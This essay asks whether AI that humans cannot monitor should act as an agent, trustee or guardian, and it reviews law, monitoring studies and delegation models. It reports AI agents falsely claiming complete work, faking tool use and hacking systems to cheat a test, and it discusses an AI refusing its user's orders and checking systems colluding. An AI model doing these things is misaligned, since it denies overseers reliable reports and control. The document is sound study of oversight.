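# Trusteeship and Guardianship as Alternatives to Agency for AI That Humans Cannot Monitor

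## Agent, trustee and guardian: three ways to act for someone else

Agency, trusteeship and guardianship are legal relationships in which one person holds power over another's affairs and must use it for the other's benefit. Lawyers call anyone in this position a fiduciary. Examples are a broker who sells a client's shares, a bank that runs a family trust, and a daughter whom a court has put in charge of her father's money. All three owe loyalty to the people they serve, but they differ in whose orders they have to follow.

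The difference matters for artificial intelligence because people now give software whole tasks instead of single questions, and such software is usually designed to act as an agent. The user gives instructions, watches the results and stops the system if it goes wrong. A user who cannot follow what the system is doing, or cannot tell good work from bad, is closer to the position of a child with a trust fund or an adult under guardianship. Trust law and guardianship law both provide for people who cannot supervise whoever acts for them. This raises the question of whether an AI that humans cannot monitor should be a trustee instead of an agent, and whether it would then become a guardian.

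Suppose an AI manages $400,000 in savings for Dana, who is 62. The market falls, and Dana orders the AI to sell all her shares. The AI advises against the sale, but she repeats the order. If the AI is her agent, it must sell. If it is her trustee, it may refuse, and if it is her guardian, it may also control what she spends.

### Agency

American lawyers usually start with the definition of agency in section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that US courts rely on heavily. Agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that they agree to another person, the agent, acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent also agrees. The agent can then change the principal's legal position, so if Dana's agent sells her shares, the law treats the sale as Dana's own.

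Consent is easy to establish. The parties seldom need a written contract, and the label they choose does not determine whether their relationship is an agency. For example, a man who writes to a client that he holds her securities as "trustee", but subject to her instructions, is her agent.

Deborah DeMott, the *Restatement*'s lead drafter, treats the principal's right of control as the feature that separates agency from other fiduciary relationships in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*. The US Supreme Court relied on this feature in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). After California's officials declined to defend a voter-approved ban on same-sex marriage in court, the campaigners behind the ballot measure tried to defend it instead. The Court held that the campaigners were not agents of California or its people, because nobody could tell them what to argue and they owed the state no fiduciary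 duties.

An agent whom nobody watches is still an agent, because agency requires only a right to control the work, whether or not anyone uses it. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, covers a person subject to another's "control or right to control the manner and means" of the work. This rule suits a principal who simply isn't watching, but it helps less if she could watch and would not understand what she saw.

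Section 8.09 supports the principal's right of control by requiring an agent to stay within the authority she has given and to comply with all her lawful instructions. DeMott explains that the principal can issue new instructions even where doing so breaks her contract with the agent. The duty also applies to senior executives. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016), a Delaware court held that a chief executive may have breached her duty by departing from the board's directions on hiring a second-in-command and by keeping changes to his pay package from the board.

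An obedient agent still has to interpret an instruction as the principal would want it interpreted when the agent acts, and to tell her what she needs to know. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites section 8.11 of the *Restatement*, which requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that are material to its duties or that the principal would wish to have. Warning Dana is therefore part of the AI's job as her agent. Once it has warned her and she has repeated the order, it must either sell or resign.

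The duty covers only lawful instructions on matters within the agency. DeMott gives the example of a broker who has lent a client money to buy shares. If the value of the account falls too far, the broker may sell the shares over the client's objection, because he is then acting as her creditor, not her agent.

The other rule, in section 3.10, is that either side can end the agent's authority at any time by telling the other, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. Powers that secure a debt or other obligation are an exception. If Dana had promised the provider a two-year contract, she might owe damages for breaking it, but the AI's authority would still end when it had notice of her decision. She should also tell her stockbroker, because under section 3.11 an agent can go on binding its former principal for as long as outsiders reasonably believe that it still has authority.

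Dana keeps her own powers throughout and can still log in and sell the shares herself. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, in contrast to fiduciaries who act as substitutes and follow their own view of the other person's best interests. Trustees and guardians are substitutes in this sense.

### Trusts

Agency involves two roles and a trust involves three. A settlor hands over property, a trustee holds and manages it, and a beneficiary benefits from it. One person can fill two of these roles. If Dana puts her own savings in trust for herself, she is both settlor and beneficiary.

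Bogert, in *Law of Trusts*, defined a trust from the beneficiary's side, as a right to the "beneficial enjoyment of property of which the legal title is in another". Legal title means that the account is in the trustee's name and the trustee has the power to sell. Beneficial ownership means that the dividends and growth are for the beneficiary. The trustee may not spend the fund on itself, and its creditors cannot take the money. Bogert added that the beneficiary can enforce this right only in equity, the body of rules developed in the English Chancellor's court, which began to enforce trusts in the late fourteenth century.

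An agent, by contrast, normally takes no title to the principal's property. Even judges can confuse the two roles. Greenleaf Trust, a trust company, discusses a case in which the trial judge treated a trustee as the beneficiaries' agent and an appeal court corrected the mistake.

The trustee gets the power to decide along with legal title. Dana no longer legally owns the shares in the trust, so she cannot sell them herself, and ordinarily she cannot make the trustee sell them either. The trustee must instead follow the terms of the trust. Many US states base their rules on the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute. Maine's version, the Maine Legislature's *Duty to administer trust*, requires a trustee to act in good faith and in accordance with the trust's terms, its purposes and "the interests of the beneficiaries". That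 list does not include the beneficiaries' orders. A New Mexico Legislature bill with similar provisions defined the terms as the settlor's intent, as shown by the trust document or other admissible evidence. The trustee's instructions therefore come from the settlor, who gave them at the start and, in the ordinary irrevocable trust, cannot add to them later.

People often accept this because the settlor did not want the beneficiary in charge, or because the trust serves several people whose interests conflict. Suppose Dana's trust supports her for life and leaves whatever remains to her adult daughter. A panicked sale at the bottom of the market would hurt them both, and the trustee owes both loyalty. Having her daughter as a second beneficiary also prevents Dana from ending the trust by herself. Under American law, a settlor who is the only beneficiary and has capacity (the legal ability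 to make the decision for herself) can generally end the trust and take the property back. If Dana were the only beneficiary, the AI's refusal would only delay her.

If the AI refused and kept the shares, it would have to justify that decision by the terms of the trust and the interests of Dana and her daughter. Its duties of loyalty would in some respects be stricter than an agent's. It would also have to keep both of them informed. The Maine Legislature's *Duty to inform and report* requires a trustee to give beneficiaries the material facts they need to protect their interests.

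Most of the *Uniform Trust Code*'s rules are defaults, which apply only where the settlor has not written something else. A settlor can give someone a power to direct the trustee, and the *Restatement* of agency calls a trustee who is under the control of the settlor or a beneficiary an "agent-trustee". A settlor can also keep the power to revoke the trust. Under the Maine Legislature's rules, the trustee of a revocable trust reports only to the settlor during the settlor's lifetime. A trust offers a real alternative to agency only when nobody holds such a power.

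### Guardianship

An agent and a trustee both get their authority from somebody's private decision, and courts get involved only if something goes wrong. A guardian's authority over another person, called the ward, comes from a court or a statute. Parents have this authority over their children automatically by law. A judge can appoint a guardian for an adult without that person's consent, but must usually first find that the person lacks capacity.

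"Guardian" is the common word for several offices whose legal names vary from place to place. The New Mexico Legislature used "conservator" for someone a court appoints to administer the estate of a minor or an adult, and kept "guardian" as a separate term. An AI with power over Dana's money would strictly be her conservator in many US states and her deputy in England.

Guardianship begins roughly where agency ends. An agent can do something for a principal only if the principal has the capacity to do it herself. Under section 3.08 of the *Restatement*, when an individual principal loses that capacity, the agent's authority to do it ends once the agent knows that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. Dana can prepare for this by signing a document, usually called a durable power of attorney, that lets her agent's authority continue after she loses capacity. If she hasn't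 signed one, someone may have to go to court.

Suppose a judge has found that Dana cannot manage her money and has made the AI guardian of her property, with full powers over it. The AI may now keep the shares despite her order to sell, as a trustee might. It may also decide how much cash she has each week, whether she can afford a holiday and which bills to pay first. A trustee controls only the property in the trust, so Dana could still spend her salary as she pleased. A guardian of her property controls her salary as well, and she cannot dismiss the guardian herself but can only ask the court to do it.

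### The relationships compared

The table gives the ordinary position in US law. Settlors, judges and legislatures can vary much of it.

| | Agent | Trustee | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The principal, with the agent's consent | The settlor, or a court if the post falls vacant | A court or a statute, usually without the ward's consent |
| Who instructs? | The principal, at any time | The settlor, once, through the terms of the trust | The court and the statute; the ward's orders do not bind |
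| Who must be told? | The principal | The beneficiaries | Chiefly the court |
| Who can end it? | The principal or the agent, by notice | A court can remove the trustee; the settlor and all the beneficiaries together can often end the trust | The court |
| Who can sue? | The principal | A beneficiary or a co-trustee; traditionally not the settlor | The ward, usually through someone who acts for her, or a replacement guardian |

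Dana, as principal, appears in every row of the agency column. As the beneficiary of a trust, she has a right to information and a right to sue, which are most useful if she can understand what she is told. As a ward, she has very little she can use without help.

### Agency in economics and in computing

In 1897 Lord Herschell, a British judge whom Kolt quotes, complained that no word is "more commonly and constantly abused" than "agent". The word is still used loosely. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem wherever one person relies on another who has different aims and better information. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic 1976 definition covers any case in which people engage someone to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. It does not require a right to give orders along the way. Company directors are agents of the shareholders in this sense, though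 under the *Restatement* they are not agents in law.

Trustees fall under the economic definition too. Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, argues that a trustee is an agent of both the settlor and the beneficiaries, since it may neglect what the settlor wanted or what the beneficiaries want now. An AI trustee might drift from the plan Dana wrote at 62, or it might follow that plan faithfully while ignoring what she needs at 80. Sitkoff argues that the law should reduce the risk of neglecting beneficiaries only as far as the settlor's original instructions allow.

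The two meanings are easy to confuse. Kolt describes getting AI systems to pursue their users' goals reliably as a principal-agent problem, and in the economists' sense it plainly is one. That does not mean the AI should be an agent in the lawyers' sense and do as its user says. Agency law and trust law are both responses to the economists' problem.

Computer scientists add a third meaning. An "AI agent" is software that pursues a goal through many steps with little human involvement, and it is probably not an agent in law. According to a comment in the *Restatement*, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent and is "at present" merely an instrument of whoever uses it. Kolt reports that this still appears to be the consensus, though it is contested. Some scholars reply that agents have always had discretion and have sometimes defied their principals, so software that does the same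 is nothing new to agency law. Others think a principal-agent relationship with a program would be unrecognisable as one.

The AI in Dana's case is therefore an agent, trustee or guardian only by analogy. Each role describes a way of designing and overseeing the system. As an agent, the AI follows its principal's instructions. As a trustee, it serves a beneficiary's interests under fixed terms. As a guardian, it decides for a person it treats as unable to decide.

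The agency model requires an AI to have what AI researchers call corrigibility, a disposition to accept and assist correction, modification and shutdown by its principal. Corrigibility resembles an agent's duties to obey and to leave when dismissed, but it describes how a system behaves rather than what a court could order. An AI trustee that refuses Dana's order to sell is not corrigible by Dana on that point, even if it would immediately yield to a judge.

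## Why an AI's principal may be unable to monitor it

A principal's powers to instruct and dismiss an agent are of little use if she doesn't know what the agent has done. She is supposed to find out by monitoring, which means observing a fiduciary's acts and judging whether they are competent and loyal. Kolt describes monitoring as a way to narrow the gap between what the agent knows and what the principal knows. It exposes an agent that ignores instructions or exceeds its mandate. Without it, the principal can't repair the damage or prevent it from happening again. Employers monitor through supervision and performance reviews, and shareholders through audits and company reports.

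Monitoring was never complete, even when all the agents were human. Watching someone work costs money, and people often hire an agent for a skill they lack, so they can't check how well the agent uses it. Kolt gives the example of a company that hires an outside engineer and does not know enough to tell whether the engineer followed the safety standards. Some work can't be assessed by anyone when it is done. When an investment adviser makes a decision, the information that would show whether it was sound may not exist yet. Dana would face both difficulties if a human adviser managed her $400,000.

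Kolt thinks AI makes these difficulties worse. An AI can act much faster than a person can follow, and a single system can serve an enormous number of people at once. Users will give it work whose results are hard to measure, such as running an online shop. It may also do things nobody predicted, for reasons nobody can interpret. Kolt concludes that human oversight is not enough on its own. Kolt cites the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who find it somewhat circular to ask people to check systems designed to outperform them.

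Kolt wants to keep agency law and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support it. Kolt considers using other AI systems as monitors but warns that they pose the same risks as the systems they monitor. Even good monitoring only finds problems. Deterring them requires other measures, and Kolt doubts that incentives and penalties designed for people would work on software.

### Five ways monitoring can fail

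"Humans cannot monitor AI" can mean at least five different things, and they have different remedies.

The simplest reason is that nobody is watching when the AI acts. Dana looks at her account once a month, and in between the AI may have traded 200 times. Human professionals also work out of sight. A surgeon's patient is under anaesthetic, and a client is often not in the room when her lawyer negotiates. A log of the AI's trades leaves out much of what produced them, even though software should be easier to watch than a surgeon or lawyer because a computer can log every step it takes. *AI Agents are not ready*, which lists obstacles to treating AI systems as legal agents, points out that control over such a system lies partly in its model weights, built-in instructions, tools and safety filters, and that the user cannot observe any of these.

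Logs can also be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI in which AI agents hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The evaluation group METR found clear evidence of faked tool use in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

Now suppose Dana has an honest and complete log. It shows that the AI moved $80,000 from shares into long-dated government bonds, but she doesn't know whether that was wise. She can't judge it by next month's prices, because good decisions sometimes lose money. Patients and legal clients have the same problem. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which proposes designing chatbots as fiduciaries, gives the example of a patient who can't know that a treatment is a poor fit. Another surgeon usually can,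 but if an AI is better than every human investor, there may be nobody who can give Dana a useful second opinion.

Dana might ask the AI for its reasons instead. It might say it bought bonds because she will retire in three years, which sounds sensible but may have had nothing to do with the trade. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, cites earlier work showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process behind its answer. Surgeons and lawyers also make their reasons neater afterwards, but a colleague with the same training can often reconstruct the original ones, and a court can question them under oath. Reasons matter most for judging loyalty. If the AI picks a fund that pays its provider a commission, the choice may be defensible on its merits, so Dana would need to know the real reason to tell whether the AI was serving her or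 the provider.

An AI can also act too fast for its principal to stop it. If the AI sells everything in two seconds, Dana may fully understand the sale and have the right to forbid it, but she is too late. A surgeon's cut and a lawyer's concession in court are just as hard to reverse, but the patient and the client can discuss them beforehand, and a human professional makes only so many such decisions in a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and on a larger scale than people can review, and the reviewers start approving things by reflex. Limiting the size of trades, or delaying large ones by a day, would solve much of this for Dana, though she would miss some opportunities.

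Finally, the AI's own report may be wrong. Dana asks whether it compared the fees of all 40 funds on offer, and it says yes, although it checked only 12. Lawyers can lie about their work too, though they risk their licences. They can also file false material without knowing it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions a case in which neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed that judgments cited in a filing did not exist, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later threw out. An unreliable report is especially damaging because most principals monitor by reading reports. The AI would write both the log summary and the explanation of the bond purchase that Dana reads.

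*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) notes that principals can be liable for negligent supervision when their agents harm other people. How much supervision the law requires depends on the context, but a user could conceivably owe damages for failing to supervise a system that she had no good means of supervising.

### How well people judge AI work

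Researchers need to know the right answer to score the people who check an AI's work. Experiments on monitoring therefore mostly use problems that humans can already solve, so they give only indirect evidence about monitoring an AI that is more capable than any human.

People do fairly badly even on these problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants were told that those checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors. For 79% of the errors they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

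Skill and effort both seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and the six beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they dealt with the error. They fixed 12 of 24 errors straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. The groups are small, but most of these people probably could have monitored the agent and did not, and they needed more time or better tools.

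*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, studied a task that AI already did better than individual people. Raters used online research to check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest with the help of search results and quotations that the AI had found.

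But when raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences that the AI had got wrong. After the raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. People can add something to a stronger system's judgment, but what they can add changes as they and the system improve, so somebody has to keep measuring it.

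People also tend to talk themselves into agreeing with a system they believe is good. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that told participants GPT-4, now an old model, was right most of the time but not always. In the first, reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The paper also reanalyses an earlier, more hopeful experiment and finds that its human judges probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, so GPT-4's age is little reason to discount these results.

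Even experts miss many errors in AI output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted mistakes and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. They rarely changed their own ratings even when they had disagreed with the AI.

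Companies nevertheless depend on human checking. A survey of 86 agent systems in use by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this reliance will get harder to justify, because users who face one approval request after another stop reading them, and people who no longer do the work lose the skill they would need to check it. If that is right, Dana could gradually stop being a competent principal.

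### AI systems as monitors

An AI monitor does not get bored, and some are already good reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. AI reviewers raised more significant points than human reviewers did, but more of their points were mistaken.

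Using several different monitors helps a good deal. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. All seven missed errors were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so combining the systems may also lead to a lot of wasted checking.

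Disloyalty often consists of leaving something out, which makes it hard to catch by checking what a fiduciary writes. An AI that never mentions a cheaper fund has written nothing false for the monitor to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges of clinical notes also have trouble detecting omissions. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, failed to make the judges usable for this purpose.

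AI monitors may also share the failings of the systems they monitor. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), human experts ranked literature reviews written by people first, but an AI judge rated GPT-5.2's reviews far above them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model judging answers picked the better one 87.7% of the time when it could have made the improvement unaided and 72.2% when it could not, so a monitor like this is less accurate on the questions where a principal most needs one.

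Having a weaker model judge a stronger one tests monitoring more directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this with programming problems and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In one condition, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In the other, a second copy of that model was added as a critic and could agree or disagree. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and had no significant effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its points. In the two pairings with no significant effect, the judge mostly treated the critic's objection as another opinion instead of checking it.

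This suggests that a second AI could help Dana even if she understands less than either system, as long as it gives her something she can check. Puzzles and code suit this approach because a wrong answer usually fails some definite test, which bad investment advice seldom does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether such methods work on research tasks that are hard to judge, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

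### Agents that misreport their work

The evidence on AI agents' own reports is more discouraging than the evidence on AI monitors. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, five kinds of file-review task, such as checking a company's payment software before release. The files were small enough for every model to read in full, but the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

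Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. When agents were told to split the work among subagents, more files were read, but the agents were no more likely to disclose the remaining gaps in the report. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simple ones did not reliably produce false claims of a complete review, so the percentages should not be taken as rates for ordinary use.

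Two other studies describe the false reports that agents make. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. Some misdescribed what the agent had observed, and others reported success that the records did not support. The sample contains only cases where a user noticed something wrong, so it cannot show how common false reports are. *Trilemma* (2026) examined agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted. Of the 135 agents that pursued the task, 41 made false claims and 66 more misled without stating anything false. In 20 of the 41 cases, the agent had already acknowledged in its written reasoning that the claim was untrue. Two leading commercial models made false claims less often, in 4 and 2 of 20 runs.

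However, many of these false reports are easy to catch. Smyth and colleagues showed that an agent had not opened a file by comparing its report with the log, which required no expertise in payment software. Dana's provider could run the same comparison automatically. She would then know whether the AI had looked at all 40 funds, though not whether the bonds were a good idea.

### The argument for a trust model

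These findings could support an argument for treating a very capable AI as a trustee:

1. Agency protects only principals who can monitor their agents.
2. The principals of superhuman AI cannot monitor it.
3. Trust law protects people who cannot monitor whoever acts for them.
4. Superhuman AI should therefore follow the trust model.

Searches of the literature have found nobody who defends all of this. It is a reconstruction, and its parts come from different writers.

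Kolt argues that principals need effective monitoring to exercise control, which is close to the first premise, but the word "only" makes the premise stronger. Agents are fiduciaries too, and Kolt quotes a well-known explanation of fiduciary duty by Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who argue that it replaces supervision beforehand with deterrence afterwards, much as the law punishes bank robbers instead of searching every customer. On that view, an agent's duty of loyalty exists partly because principals can't watch everything. The premise is more plausible if it concerns only the principal's right of control, which is the protection special to agency. Even then, some control needs little monitoring, since Dana can order the AI to sell and check whether the cash arrives.

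Kolt and Mitchell and colleagues support a weaker version of the second premise, that human oversight is currently inadequate. The stronger claim, that humans cannot monitor the AI, is a forecast. The experiments show people missing errors they could have found, and Jain and colleagues show people improving on a system that was more accurate than they were. Superhuman ability doesn't always prevent checking either, since a simple program can verify a formal mathematical proof however clever the system that wrote it. The premise is strongest for work like Dana's investments, where results arrive late and luck makes them hard to interpret.

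The third premise fits the familiar use of trusts for young children, who can't supervise a bank. But Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that trusts were traditionally required to have identifiable beneficiaries so that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. If so, traditional trust law provided for monitoring rather than doing without it.

*Law Informs Code* (2022) comes closest to the conclusion. It compares the AI of its day to a company that provides a stock index, and future AI to a trustee handling complicated private investments, and recommends heavier fiduciary duties as systems advance. But an agent could also owe heavier duties, so this does not require taking away the user's right to give orders. *Trust Law and AI* (2024), a handbook chapter, holds that an AI should be able to serve as trustee of a trust that someone has deliberately set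 up. A person could accept this and still want an AI that books their flights to follow their instructions.

Other writers keep agency as their model. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet when designing AI, but does not apply it directly. The Information Law Institute's *AI and Accountability*, a research programme at New York University, studies which institutions could hold AI systems to an agent's fiduciary duties, though *AI agent agency* expresses doubt that liability can discipline these systems.

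### Clients who cannot judge their lawyers

The obvious objection to the first premise is that most clients cannot judge their lawyers' work, yet their lawyers are still agents. A client facing a complicated lawsuit may not understand any of the documents her lawyer files, but she still decides whether to settle and can dismiss him at any time. The judge and the opposing lawyers read what he files, and a professional body can discipline him. Agency protects her because other people can monitor the lawyer when she can't. By the same reasoning, Dana could keep her AI as an agent and pay a rival company's AI to check it.

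A defender of the trust model can reply that the people checking the lawyer are mostly other lawyers. They have roughly his skill, and some of them gain by exposing his mistakes. An AI that was better than every human expert would have no human peers, so only other AI systems could check it in this way, and they have the blind spots described above. If the two systems disagreed about the bonds, Dana would also have to decide what to do, and she could judge that dispute no better than she could judge the original trade.

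This reply is weaker than it looks, because Dana can benefit from the disagreement without knowing which system is right. She can require both systems to agree before any large trade goes ahead, and she will lose some good trades but avoid some bad ones. The rule fails if both systems make the same mistake or work together against her, and the evidence so far doesn't show how often very capable systems would do either.

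The reply also counts against trusteeship, because a trustee that nobody can check is as free to neglect Dana as an agent would be. Both models need an enforcer, a third party able to hold the AI to account. The first premise should therefore say that agency protects principals who can monitor their agents or have someone reliable to do it for them, and the same condition applies to trusts.

The case for a trust then has to rest on the trustee's freedom to refuse orders, which an agent lacks. Someone who can't judge her AI's decisions may not be able to judge her own instructions to it either. Dana's order to sell in a falling market might be a mistake she would regret at 80. If so, she could be better off having given up the power to give such orders.

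## When giving up binding instructions helps the principal

Economists and AI researchers have each studied when someone does better by leaving a decision to a party who knows more. The economists usually imagine a manager and a better-informed employee, and the AI researchers imagine a person who can switch off a robot. Although neither group was writing about trusts, we can use their models to test whether Dana would gain from an AI that is allowed to refuse her orders.

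### Delegation and advice

Suppose the best fraction of Dana's $400,000 to hold in shares is θ, which lies between 0 and 1. Dana thinks every value is equally likely, and only the AI knows the true one. If the fraction invested is *a*, her loss is (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The AI aims for θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. A bias of 0.1 means it always aims for ten percentage points more in shares than is best for her, perhaps because its provider earns commission on them.

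If Dana ignored the AI, her best guess would be 0.5 and her average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegated fully, the AI would invest θ + *b* every time and her loss would always be *b*². With a bias of 0.1, that loss is 0.01, about an eighth of her average loss when she decides alone.

She could also keep the decision and ask for advice. But she knows that the AI leans towards shares, so she would discount its advice, and it would exaggerate to compensate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

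With a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. Dana responds to each report by investing the interval's midpoint, either 0.15 or 0.65. If θ is exactly 0.3, the AI prefers an investment of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. It prefers the low report when θ is below 0.3 and the high report when θ is above it, so it has no reason to lie about the interval. θ falls in an interval of width *w* with probability *w*, and the average loss there is *w*²/12. Dana's overall expected loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which is about three times the loss of 0.01 from letting the biased AI decide.

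Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal does better to delegate to an informed agent than to ask it for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In Dana's example, full delegation beats advice whenever the bias is small enough for advice to reveal anything.

With a bias of 0.3, the AI would recommend more shares almost whatever the truth was, so Dana learns nothing from it and her loss is back to 0.083. Full delegation would now give her a loss of 0.09, so she should ignore the AI. The two options break even at a bias of about 0.29.

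Dana can improve on full delegation by setting a ceiling of 1 − *b* on the fraction the AI may invest. The AI can then use its knowledge freely when θ is low, and the ceiling limits how much it invests when θ is high.

| Average loss to Dana | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Taking advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Delegating fully | 0.010 | 0.090 |
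| Delegating with a ceiling of 1 − *b* | 0.009 | 0.054 |

The last arrangement looks a lot like a trust. Dana sets the terms once, and the AI decides within them without further orders. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An agent that expects a veto proposes whatever it thinks will pass, so the principal learns less of what the agent knows.

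Keeping the final decision may also give Dana less control than it seems to. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this literature to AI decision support. It uses Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If the AI picks the three portfolios Dana sees and describes their risks, it may largely determine her choice before she signs anything.

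In practice, people seem to get more out of advice than the theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a manager chose one of three projects and only the worker knew the circumstances. In most circumstances the two agreed on the best project, but in one their preferences were opposed. Managers could ask the worker for a message or delegate the choice, and if they delegated they could rule out some projects. They often kept the decision. Workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed and misled the manager when they did not, so the messages were still useful. This may be partly because some people dislike lying or take messages at face value. Given how often AI agents misreport their work, Dana shouldn't count on an agent to dislike lying.

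### When the principal does not know the bias

All the figures in the table assume that Dana knows *b*. She needs it to choose between delegating and deciding alone, and to set the ceiling. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for AI systems. According to *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025), one reason is that developers, platforms and advertisers can act as "shadow principals" who shape an AI's aims in ways its user cannot detect.

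Suppose the AI's bias is probably 0.05, which is close to perfect loyalty, but might be 1. At a bias of 1, it would borrow money to hold shares worth far more than Dana's whole savings. Let *p* be the probability of the large bias. Full delegation has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × 0.0025 + *p* × 1, which exceeds the 0.083 expected loss from guessing once *p* passes about 8%. Dana would therefore do better by guessing even if she were 90% sure that her AI was almost perfectly loyal.

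The average bias is a misleading guide to whether Dana should delegate. When the large bias has a 10% chance, the average is only 0.145, and if she knew the bias was exactly 0.145, she should delegate. But a disloyal AI, though rare, raises her loss by about 0.92 compared with guessing, while a loyal one lowers it by only about 0.08.

Limiting the AI's choices helps a good deal because it restrains a disloyal AI much more than a loyal one. If Dana forbids borrowing, so that *a* can't exceed 1, she can tolerate a 24% chance of the large bias. If that chance is 8% and she sets the ceiling at 0.78, her expected loss falls to about 0.018, far below the 0.083 she would lose by guessing. Unknown bias is therefore a stronger objection to unlimited discretion than to discretion within fixed terms.

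However, Dana can't set even the ceiling without knowing something about the bias. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who knows neither how likely each state of the world is nor how strong the agent's bias is. Her best rule is the one she would use if she knew the agent had the largest possible bias, but she still has to know how large that is and that the bias points upwards. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) also drops the assumption that the principal knows the odds, but still assumes she knows the agent's preferences. A ceiling on shares wouldn't help Dana if the AI's real bias was towards funds that paid its provider, since it could hold the right fraction in shares and still choose the wrong funds.

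*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a case where the AI wants either to help or to do harm, and nobody can tell which. A hospital knows that 30% of its patients need a treatment, but not which 30%. It can give the AI further facts about the patients and ask how those facts relate to need. Each correct treatment counts as +1 and each mistaken one as −1. If the hospital gives the AI only a fact that singles out a tenth of the patients, a helpful AI can get that tenth treated correctly, and a harmful one can get at most a tenth treated by mistake.

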